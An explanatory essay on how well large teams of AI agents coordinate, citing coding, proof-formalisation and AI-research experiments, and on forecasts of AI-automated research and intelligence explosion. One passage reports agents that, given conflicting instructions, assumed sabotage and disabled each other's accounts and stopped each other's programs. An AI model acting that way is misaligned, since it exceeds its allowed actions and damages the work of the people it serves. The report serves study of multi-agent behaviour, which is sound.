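Agents don't get tired or share a bonus, so under the free-riding model they have no reason to hold back. Their behaviour can still resemble loafing. The coding company Cursor ran hundreds of agents at once on shared projects, as Wilson Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. At first, all the agents had equal status and chose their own tasks. They avoided difficult problems and made small, safe changes, so the code kept changing for long periods without progress.

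People in the large crisis-mapping teams also chose easier work, but they put in less effort overall, whereas Cursor's agents stayed busy. Small changes are less likely to clash with other agents' work, so the agents may have been avoiding conflicts. An experimenter could test this by copying the sham rope-pulling study, giving an agent a project to itself but sometimes telling it that nineteen others were working on it too. If the agent avoided hard tasks only when told it had colleagues, that would look much more like loafing.

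Cursor solved most of its coordination problems by giving its agents different roles. Planners explored the code, created tasks, and could appoint other planners for particular areas. Each worker completed one assigned task at a time and ignored the rest of the project. After each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue. This made a particular agent responsible for each hard problem, which also tends to reduce loafing in people.

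With this arrangement, agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). In its account, Cursor doesn't say how far one agent would have got, so the account is better evidence about how to organise a large team than about how much a large team helps.

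Agents can also work against each other when their instructions conflict. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. The agents assumed they were being sabotaged and began disabling each other's accounts and stopping each other's programs. Some models usually agreed a truce (Mythos 5 did so in 98% of runs), but others often ended the conflict by force or never settled it.

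A lab could have a milder version of this problem if its researchers' agents compete for the same chips. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated users who shared resources such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget. Some of a human organisation's incentive problems could therefore remain after automation, because the agents act for people who want different things.

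### Communication

Cursor's first system used a shared file in which agents claimed tasks. Only one agent could change the file at a time, and agents often kept it locked too long or failed to unlock it. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three would have, which corresponds to a λ of 0.23 to 0.37. Much of this loss was avoidable, because Cursor later ran hundreds of workers with few conflicts.

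Even without such faults, every agent needs enough information about the project to do its part. In the Vals AI test, each of Opus's helpers had its own copy of the specification and its own record of the work, and had to reread both at every step. At maximum effort, the helpers together reread 224 million tokens for a typical application, compared with 55 million for an agent working alone. A person can remember the main points of a specification after reading it once, so this rereading is specific to the way current agents work.

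*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents building web applications and found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight. Total use kept rising as the team grew, so a team of eight doesn't necessarily use the fewest tokens to build an application. At that size, adding an agent increases the total by about the average agent's use.

Agents can also fail to share important information. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job applicants. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that together pointed to the right one. With most models, groups chose correctly only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, so better models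 seem to reduce this problem but don't yet eliminate it.

### Duplication and similar ideas

Trammell's warning that copies of one system may duplicate each other's work has some experimental support. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a shared game, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents could build anything impressive, and over half chose either a program that draws realistic light or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

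Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt at a problem has a 20% chance of success. Five unrelated attempts have a 67% chance of at least one success. If five copies of an agent always try the same thing and get the same result, the chance stays at 20%. If they do this half the time and make unrelated attempts otherwise, the chance is 44%, less than the 49% for three unrelated attempts.

These examples don't give a general rate of duplication. Using the same branch name wastes almost nothing, while running the same failed experiment twice can waste thousands of chip-hours. Kim and colleagues report redundancy of 0.41 to 0.50 in their communicating teams, but they describe this measure both as the share of subtasks that several agents did and as the similarity of the agents' written output. Agents can write similar text while checking each other's work, so the figure doesn't mean that teams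 wasted nearly half their effort.

For AI research, a more useful measure would be the number of distinct approaches that 1, 10 or 100 copies of an agent propose for the same problem. Experimenters could give that problem to the same number of human researchers, or of agents based on different models, and compare the counts. When counting, they should check whether the approaches fail for the same reason, because two ideas that look different can depend on the same mistake.

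Simple rules may reduce duplicated work among agents. Park and colleagues had each agent claim a numbered slot and declare an approach that differed from those already claimed. An agent that adopted another agent's better method had to keep one meaningful difference in its own approach. The successful teams used these rules, so the experiment doesn't show how well the same agents would have done without them.

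Assigning each agent a separate place to search also works if the places are known in advance. Anthropic tested two groups of agents looking for security flaws in software. In one group, each agent worked independently on an assigned part. In the other, 45 agents shared a forum and chose where to look. The independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, and the agents with a forum found 266 using 27 million. Roughly half of the 266 were outside the areas the independent agents had searched. Inside those areas, the two groups found a similar number of flaws per token, so the freedom to search elsewhere explains much of the difference.

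### Merging the work

The Lego builders lost time when they had to fit their parts together, and AI agents also have trouble combining their work. *CooperBench* (2026) contains more than 600 programming tasks in which two agents each add a different feature to the same software. The agents can message each other as they work, and their changes conflict if they don't coordinate. Pairs succeeded 30% less often than single agents that added both features. The pairs and single agents had the same work to do, but may not have used the same amount of compute.

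Anthropic's game-building experiment shows that this loss can grow with team size. Groups of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours, each on its own machine, and submitted changes to a shared project. With two early-2026 models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of changes merged into the game fell steeply as the group grew. Groups of 80 submitted 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted.

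Agents running newer models merged most of their changes. Those running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so mainly by each working on separate files, much as a large company reduces communication by dividing its work into modules. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged a large share of their changes while also working extensively on shared files. Telling agents to form particular teams, or making one the chief executive, made little difference, so Cursor's success with planners and workers may not carry over to every project.

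The games were bad under every arrangement. They ran too fast or too slowly for people to play and had confusing controls. A team can therefore merge nearly all the code it writes and still produce a bad product. Cursor also found that adding more checks doesn't always help. It removed an agent meant to control quality and resolve conflicts because the agent delayed more work than it helped.

### Why proofs divide well

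Some of the most successful large agent teams have worked on mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic, they wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens.

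The researchers' first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They then moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform whose creators include two members of Columbia University's DAPLab (2026). Its map links each mathematical statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Agents can ask which unproved statements are ready to work on, and search plain-language descriptions for results to reuse.

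A proof suits this arrangement because a formal statement specifies exactly what an agent must prove. Suppose a theorem follows from statements A and B. One agent can prove A and another can prove B. A third can show that A and B imply the theorem before the first two have finished, because it needs to read only the statements. Lean checks each piece automatically, so a mistake in one agent's work can't pass unnoticed into another's.

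Anthropic reports that agents proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them, leaving fewer than 3% unused. Agents may still have duplicated work by proving nearly the same fact twice and using both versions. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* includes a timeline from August 7 to August 17 with a running total of theorems proved, but this total is a poor measure of progress, because a hundred easy theorems may matter less than one that completes a major part of the proof.

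Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even larger project, a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. The company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced the computer-checked version, 43.1 million lines long, in 24 days. The team had to resolve 34 notable problems in the published record, as well as many smaller errors.

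People did a lot to prepare and guide that work. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues name 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* and show the blueprint they gave the agents at the start. Mathematicians had already divided the proof into thousands of smaller published results, so the agents didn't have to discover the overall argument. An AI lab looking for a better way to train a model has no such list of steps known to lead to one.

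Proofs also contain long chains of dependent results. By August 2026, a Chinese–British project called FormaTheoria had checked four theorems on the way to the same classification. Han (2026) reported in *China Science Daily* that running independent tasks in parallel made the work 4.2 times as fast as doing them one after another. The longest chain among the project's 30,298 statements and definitions was 458 steps long. If every item took equally long and had to wait for the items it depends on, an unlimited number of agents could finish at most 66 times as fast as one agent. Proving a result before its prerequisites are ready can raise this limit.

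### From dozens of agents to a thousand

Anthropic later repeated the Fermat proof with 1,000 agents and a newer model, an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the team took 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the original time. It used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. No researcher directed the agents, and they worked without Prove2Me, using only general tools and a shared database where they claimed tasks and left notes.

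The extra agents weren't the only reason for the speed. The newer model may have been better at mathematics, and the team started with 47 results that the first one had already proved. It also received a list of 60 statements to prove and a sketch of the proof, so it didn't have to divide up the whole problem itself.

The token counts suggest that the thousand agents weren't all busy. Two billion tokens over 28.7 hours is about 70,000 per agent per hour. Even if the first team had 99 agents, the most that "dozens" could reasonably mean, each would have written about 230,000 per hour. Many agents on the larger team may have been waiting for work or for Lean to finish checking. Security checks before every command may also have slowed them down. A test with the same model, starting materials and safeguards, but different numbers of agents, could separate these causes.

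Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said the original result showed what formalisation can do but revealed nothing about mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The agents translated a known proof into a form a computer can check. This is valuable, but it leaves out the part of research where nobody knows whether the goal can be achieved.

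### Teams doing AI research

Several experiments have used more than one agent to do AI research. A popular task uses nanochat, a program for training a small language model. Agents change the training program, run it within a fixed budget and keep the changes that improve the model's predictions of unseen text. Researchers can score each attempt automatically, which makes the task easier to study than most work at a lab.

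*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that four agents working in parallel did no better than one on a nanochat task. They did help on three other problems, including a programming contest where they raised the average best score by 21%. But the parallel agents improved that score by only another 1.2% over the second half of the budget.

Letting agents communicate didn't prevent this slowdown, but discarding their working history and starting fresh sessions helped. On one problem, a team that did this finished 15% above the parallel agents. Cursor also needed to restart its agents periodically to stop them from drifting or getting stuck on one approach. Part of the apparent limit on team size may therefore come from agents carrying too much of their own history.

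*AutoScientists* (2026) reports a more encouraging result on nanochat. Its agents organised themselves into three teams, which worked on the model's design, the training schedule and the method of adjusting the model. They found seven improvements, while a single agent found none in 100 experiments. But one of the seven was a new measurement of the starting program's score to allow for random variation, and the count doesn't show how much the model improved. The comparison also changed both the number of agents and how they were organised, so it doesn't separate the effects of the two.

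Park and colleagues tested agents on a different machine-learning problem, which was to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. After 96 hours, a team of four agents had a 1,957-byte program, compared with 3,160 bytes for the best independent agent and 2,461 for the best known human solution. The team members combined each other's improvements and reused ideas from failed attempts, so in this test they gained more from sharing results than from making four attempts.

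*AIRA_2* (2026) goes further and gives a formula for how performance on machine-learning tasks depends on the number of subagents, N, and the time they have, t:

P = 100 × g ÷ (g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

Here P is performance out of 100, and α, β and γ are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If β were 1, going from one subagent to two would multiply g by 1.58, but going from eight to 16 would multiply it by only 1.29. The researchers chose a formula with diminishing returns before fitting it, so the fit is not independent proof that returns diminish. The formula also implies that enough subagents could reach nearly perfect performance however short the time, which can't be true for work with steps that must happen in order.

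Adding agents is easier to justify if each one gets its own equipment. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each additional agent came with another robot to test its ideas on, and larger groups found a successful way to control the robots much sooner. A lab that added agents without adding chips wouldn't get the same benefit.

In *Athanor* (2026), a longer project, a team of agents turned a raw language model into a general assistant about as good as the version its developer had released. The agents ran 500 jobs without human direction. They mostly recombined known methods, settled early on one recipe, and checked the format of their training data much more often than its accuracy. Adding more agents with the same habits might produce more versions of that recipe without finding a better one.

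Many of these tasks have a score that a computer can calculate within hours. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) lists several earlier systems that also worked towards a fixed score, such as training speed or a benchmark result. Much of a lab's research has no such quick test. Estimating λ for that research would require varying the number of agents working on it, once with experiment compute fixed and once with compute growing in proportion to the number of agents.

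The answer could change as developers train models for teamwork. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argued that many agent teams relied on carefully written prompts and that developers would increasingly train agents to cooperate instead. The later Claude models merged code better than the early ones, which suggests that some coordination losses can shrink within months, far faster than a human organisation could replace its staff.

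## Forecasts for labs staffed largely by AI

Some people expect a very large AI workforce to disappoint, because large human organisations get less from each member than small ones do. Others expect AI staff to avoid most of this loss, because they don't need to be motivated and can share what they know.

Low output per head doesn't by itself justify pessimism. If λ is 0.4, a thousandfold increase in staff cuts output per head by 98% but still makes research effort 16 times as large. No company would pay human salaries on those terms, but a lab might accept them if each extra AI researcher costs little to run. Pessimists need to show that total progress would stall, and that depends on whether the causes of lower output per head in large human organisations also affect AI.

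### Which losses carry over

The optimists' case is strongest on motivation. An agent doesn't compare its bonus with a colleague's, although agents that act for different people can still work against each other. The decline in the quality of later hires, which alone lowered λ to 0.73 in an earlier example, should also disappear. Trammell adds that AI researchers will presumably not leave to found competitors, which some growth models treat as a great advantage.

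Coordination gives each side some support. New copies can start with the same files and experiment logs as the old ones, so a lab avoids most of the training that slowed Brooks's imaginary project. But the copies still have to learn what thousands of others discover after they start. Trammell expects a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together when labs switch from people to AI, and expects further increases to require research again.

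Today's AI copies differ from each other much less than human colleagues do, which supports the pessimistic forecasts for now. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects developers eventually to make copies that differ from each other more than human colleagues do.

Labs staffed largely by AI would still have to wait for experiments and share scarce chips, since neither problem depends on the researchers being human. The chip shortage could even get worse, because AI researchers run on chips that the lab could otherwise use for experiments.

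### Three imaginary companies

Few people can picture what 200,000 very fast AI researchers could achieve, but most can imagine having too little time and too few colleagues. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) uses that intuition to compare three companies. It measures their compute in H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
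|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | All like the median at a leading lab | Mixed, as at a leading lab after rapid hiring | All like the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

AutomatedCorp represents a lab whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so they fit 50 years of work into one calendar year. The comparison holds total compute equal, but the experiments must still run within that calendar year. For example, a training run that would take five years on 50,000 chips would have to finish in about five weeks on 2.5 million chips.

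Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in a week. They think the gap between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so they expect AutomatedCorp to make progress at least 10 times faster, with a best guess of 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp would have reason to expect only a small speedup from automation.

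The two steps in headcount are deliberately unequal, with NormalCorp five times the size of SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp 50 times the size of NormalCorp. If λ is 0.7 for the smaller step and 0.3 for the larger, effective labour grows about 3.1-fold (5^0.7) in the first and about 3.2-fold (50^0.3) in the second. The thought experiment therefore already includes the assumption that adding people helps much less in a large organisation.

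Most of the 20-fold speed-up must then come from how fast and how able the researchers are. Suppose, for illustration, that progress rises with the square root of effective labour when compute is fixed, and that the better staff are worth 2.5 times as much labour per head. Higher speed then makes progress √50, or 7.1, times as fast, greater ability multiplies that by 1.6, and larger numbers multiply it by 1.8, for a total of 20. If the 196,000 additional researchers contributed nothing, progress would still be 11 times as fast. If they did contribute and λ stayed at 0.7 for the larger step, progress would be 44 times as fast.

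An AI lab can also run fewer copies of a model at higher speed, an option that employers of humans don't have. In the thought experiment, the chips that run 200,000 researchers at 50 times human speed could run about 10 million at human speed. If λ is 0.3, those 10 million would supply about 10 times NormalCorp's effective labour, while the 200,000 faster ones would supply about 160 times. The greater the losses from working in parallel, the more a lab gains from using fewer, faster copies. But running a model faster uses chips less efficiently, which limits how far a lab can take this approach.

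### Does gaining labour help as much as losing it hurts?

The estimate for AutomatedCorp is too high if losing labour hurts a lab more than gaining it helps. Among several reasons why this might be true, Greenblatt and Lifland consider that people waste part of any week getting started and switching between tasks, so they do less than a fiftieth of a year's work in a week. On the other hand, fifty years might be more than 50 times as useful as one year, but Greenblatt and Lifland concede that having only a week is probably the greater handicap.

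SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp raises everyone to roughly the level of the best without making the best any better. If a few exceptional people choose most of the important experiments, losing them could slow research more than copying them would speed it up.

A lab may also have found a sensible balance between people and chips, so that losing much of either would hurt more than adding much would help. Similarly, a farm with a hundredth of its usual water loses most of its wheat, but a farm with a hundred times as much gains little. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much for AI, because research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. They argue that if research worked well only within a narrow range of compute per person, it should have left that range long ago.

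A reader objected that the number of experiments close to the size of the best models hadn't grown in that time, and that this number may be what limits progress. The data on labs' budgets left the same question open. The post's author replied that a lab could aim for smaller models. Using a thousandth of the training compute would set a lab back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which a lab working 20 times as fast could recover in a few months. The reader found this plausible but doubted that anyone could have invented reasoning models by experimenting at the scale of GPT-2.

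A more general reply uses a thought experiment about aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. A human lab would look like AutomatedCorp to them, and they could make the same arguments that so much extra speed would be wasted. So without evidence that human labs are close to an absolute limit, there is little reason to expect the benefits of speed to run out at exactly our own. This is a fair argument against assuming a sudden drop in returns, but it can't support a particular number, and the tenfold figure for SlowCorp is still an intuition.

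The thought experiment also assumes that developers have stopped copies from thinking alike, so it leaves out the loss that identical staff are most likely to suffer. It does account for the chips needed to run the AI staff, which take up a fifth of the total. If progress also rises with the square root of experiment compute, research is about 11% slower than it would be with the same staff and all the chips free for experiments.

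### A ceiling on useful researchers

Trammell's July 2026 model puts a ceiling on effective research, which the formula L^λ does not. In his model, effective research is the smaller of the raw research inputs and the parallelisation technology available to divide, coordinate and recombine their work. He gives Anthropic's agent teams as an example of this technology, because they let one project use more compute at once.

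Suppose a lab's tools can coordinate at most 20,000 researchers. This limit has no effect as the lab grows from 4,000 researchers to 20,000, but if the lab then grows to 200,000, the extra 180,000 add nothing until the tools improve. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them. If so, an exponent that economists estimate from past data describes growth below the limit and can't be used to find where the limit is.

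This matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the feedback from better AI to faster research could overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements. In models of this kind, the test is whether the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs that produced it. Trammell's ceiling creates three possible outcomes for a lab that passes the test:

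- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research inputs, the ceiling doesn't slow anything and the usual forecast stands.
- If it improves faster than the general technological frontier but more slowly than research inputs, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

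If algorithms have improved more slowly than research inputs have grown, there is no explosion when inputs are fixed, with or without a ceiling. Past growth rates can therefore still rule out an explosion in Trammell's model, but they can no longer show that one would happen.

Trammell proposes giving groups of AI agents of increasing size a well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Experimenters could see when additional agents begin to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools postpone that point. Giving every group the same starting program and deadline would partly separate the effect of group size from the effect of improvements becoming harder to find. But a more successful group will reach the harder improvements sooner, so experimenters would need to track progress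 throughout the test, not just at the end.

Trammell also suggests studying past improvements to NanoGPT. If most of them work independently of each other, many researchers could have found them at the same time, but if each one helps only in combination with earlier ones, even a larger workforce might have had to find them in sequence.

Cursor's success in reorganising its coding agents suggests that coordination tools can improve quickly. But coding agents can often check whether their work functions, and the improvement may reach a much lower limit in research that has no quick test.

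Tom Davidson has criticised the model. A commentator on the exchange agreed with his objections to using it to predict when AI will automate research, but not with his objections to using it to predict how fast progress will be after that. The distinction is reasonable, because a ceiling far above today's workforce would hardly affect the years before automation.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) got a more explosive result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They simulated an economy that fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth became infinite within six years, helped by a second feedback loop in which higher output pays for more research. They found that bottlenecks don't change the outcome if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. But automating every task would not remove Trammell's ceiling, because a lab could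 still have more AI researchers than it could coordinate.

### The penalty in three forecasts

Two well-known forecasts consider almost the same workforce, with 30 AI researchers for each human one, all working 30 times as fast. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a λ of 0.6 and assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of effective labour. The exponent on headcount is therefore 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace of software progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and making them 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a combined factor of 15.

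Forethought then chose a more cautious range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easier improvements. Its simulations gave a 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses surveys and guesses instead of an exponent. They estimated that researchers with a thirtieth of their compute would work at 22% of full speed, so making researchers 30 times as fast would speed up progress about 7 times. Having 30 times as many would multiply this by another 3, and making all of them as good as the best would multiply it by another 2.5. The group published a new model in December 2025.

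These three factors come to about 52, but Kokotajlo and Lifland halved the total to 26 because copies of one system would share blind spots. This shrinks the benefit of having 30 times as many researchers from a factor of 3 to about 1.5. They call the size of this reduction a wild guess, with a range from almost nothing to nearly three-quarters of the total. For their forecast, measuring how differently AI copies think would be at least as useful as a better estimate of λ.

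Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, don't set λ separately. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in human staff, compute or other outside inputs, which requires that

return to R&D × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

The return to R&D is the quantity called r in earlier estimates. In the data they used, algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and put the last term at about 6.5. The condition then holds if one more point on the index raises research effort by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

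Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, the best Claude models gained 16 points, and Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from a similar model. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but also that the benefit of each point has been rising. Two of the paper's co-authors wrote in a note for METR that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

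The calculation uses a return to R&D from a period when most researchers were human, so it assumes that additional AI researchers would run into the same losses. The optimists and pessimists disagree about this assumption. Trammell co-wrote the paper, but its calibration doesn't include his ceiling.

| Forecast | Result with its own assumption | If losses from size are larger | If losses from size are smaller |
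|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, simple calculation | 15 times as fast (λ = 0.6) | 9 times (λ = 0.3) | 30 times (λ = 1) |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | 26 times as fast (extra staff add a factor of 3) | 13 times (a factor of 1.5) | 52 times (a factor of 6) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Self-sustaining above 15% per index point | Above 31% (λ half as large) | Above 8% (λ twice as large) |

Only the penalty changes in the last two columns. In the first two forecasts, a much harsher penalty roughly halves the speed-up but leaves it large, because most of the speed-up comes from faster or better researchers. The third result is more sensitive to the penalty. If λ for AI staff were twice the value behind the historical data, the 9% estimate would already exceed the threshold, and progress would be accelerating by itself.

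Forethought's simulation shows why it matters what is kept fixed. It uses an estimate of r from data, with a median of 1.2, so the penalty affects only the pace of acceleration. With the simulation's headcount exponent of 0.3, each doubling of software efficiency at first takes about 3% less time than the one before, compared with about 7% less if the exponent were 0.6.

But r equals λ times labour's weight, divided by β. With Forethought's median values, this is 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25, or 1.2. If AI staff had a λ of 0.4 and β stayed the same, r would fall to 0.8, and progress would slow down after the initial jump instead of accelerating. λ therefore affects the pace if a forecaster uses it to reinterpret old data, and the outcome if the forecaster expects AI researchers to differ from the human ones who produced that data.

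### Work that AI can't speed up

Kokotajlo and Lifland also forecast much larger speed-ups for later systems, up to 2,000 times for AI that far exceeds people at every mental task. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that such figures require nearly every part of AI research to accelerate. By Amdahl's law, a lab can become 2,000 times as fast only if no more than 0.05% of its original work stays at human pace. A lab's work includes running experiments, collecting data, designing tests and checking safety, and some of it may be hard to automate.

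In the discussion that followed, the post's author accepted that the argument mostly depended on a misunderstanding. The forecast counts a milestone as reached only once AI has learned to do whatever the lab's researchers do. The objection may still apply to how long labs take to reach those milestones.

One reader thought the post should have paid more attention to compute. If someone made a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians and ran them a thousand times as fast, mathematics would presumably advance more than a thousand times as fast. The copies would be just as hard to coordinate as AI researchers, but they wouldn't have to wait for chips to finish an experiment. This suggests that compute limits extreme speed-ups more than coordination does, but the example also rests on intuition.

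Progress can stall even if AI does all the research on one part of a problem. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system with two kinds of algorithm, only one of which AI can improve. Suppose each uses half the compute in a training run. AI researchers could then reduce the total compute by at most half, however many of them worked on it. The lab would progress quickly at first and then slow down, and an observer might wrongly conclude that its AI workforce had become too large to manage.

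### What the data from 2026 can show

Labs have begun to publish figures on how much AI contributes to their own work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 report for Anthropic in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This figure measures code rather than research results, and it doesn't show how many agents helped each engineer.

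Favaro and Clark also compared how well Claude models and human researchers make decisions in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This percentage measures a model's judgement, not how much an extra copy adds when thousands are already working, so it could keep rising even if the copies constantly repeated each other's experiments.

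Cunningham and colleagues also quote a figure from OpenAI that comes closer to measuring the size of the AI workforce. The share of research compute that OpenAI spent on running AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. The figure doesn't show where the share started, so the effect on experiments is unclear. Experiments would have lost a large part of their compute if the share rose from 0.3% to 30%, but very little if it rose from 0.01% to 1%.

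The two companies' figures cannot be meaningfully combined to estimate λ. If 100 times the AI labour made engineers eight times as productive, the exponent would be 0.45, close to Davidson's preferred λ of 0.4. But the 100-fold figure is a share of compute, not a number of researchers, and the eightfold figure comes from a different company and a longer period. Anthropic's models also became much more capable over that period, so its engineers may be producing more code because the agents are better, not because there are more of them.

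Even if additional AI labour caused the whole increase, we would need to know how much labour was added to estimate λ. An eightfold gain fits a λ of 0.9 with about ten times as much labour, or a λ of 0.3 with about a thousand times as much. The figures are good evidence that AI has become more useful to the labs, but they don't show whether large numbers of agents work together efficiently.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lab could measure how much labour and compute each contribute to progress by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of both, perhaps using AI agents in place of people to reduce the cost. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If they answered 1.3 times as much for researchers alone and 1.9 times for both, a shortage of compute would explain most of why doubling the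 researchers doesn't double progress. If they answered 1.3 and 1.4, more compute would barely help, and the lab would have to look for the problem in how its researchers work together.
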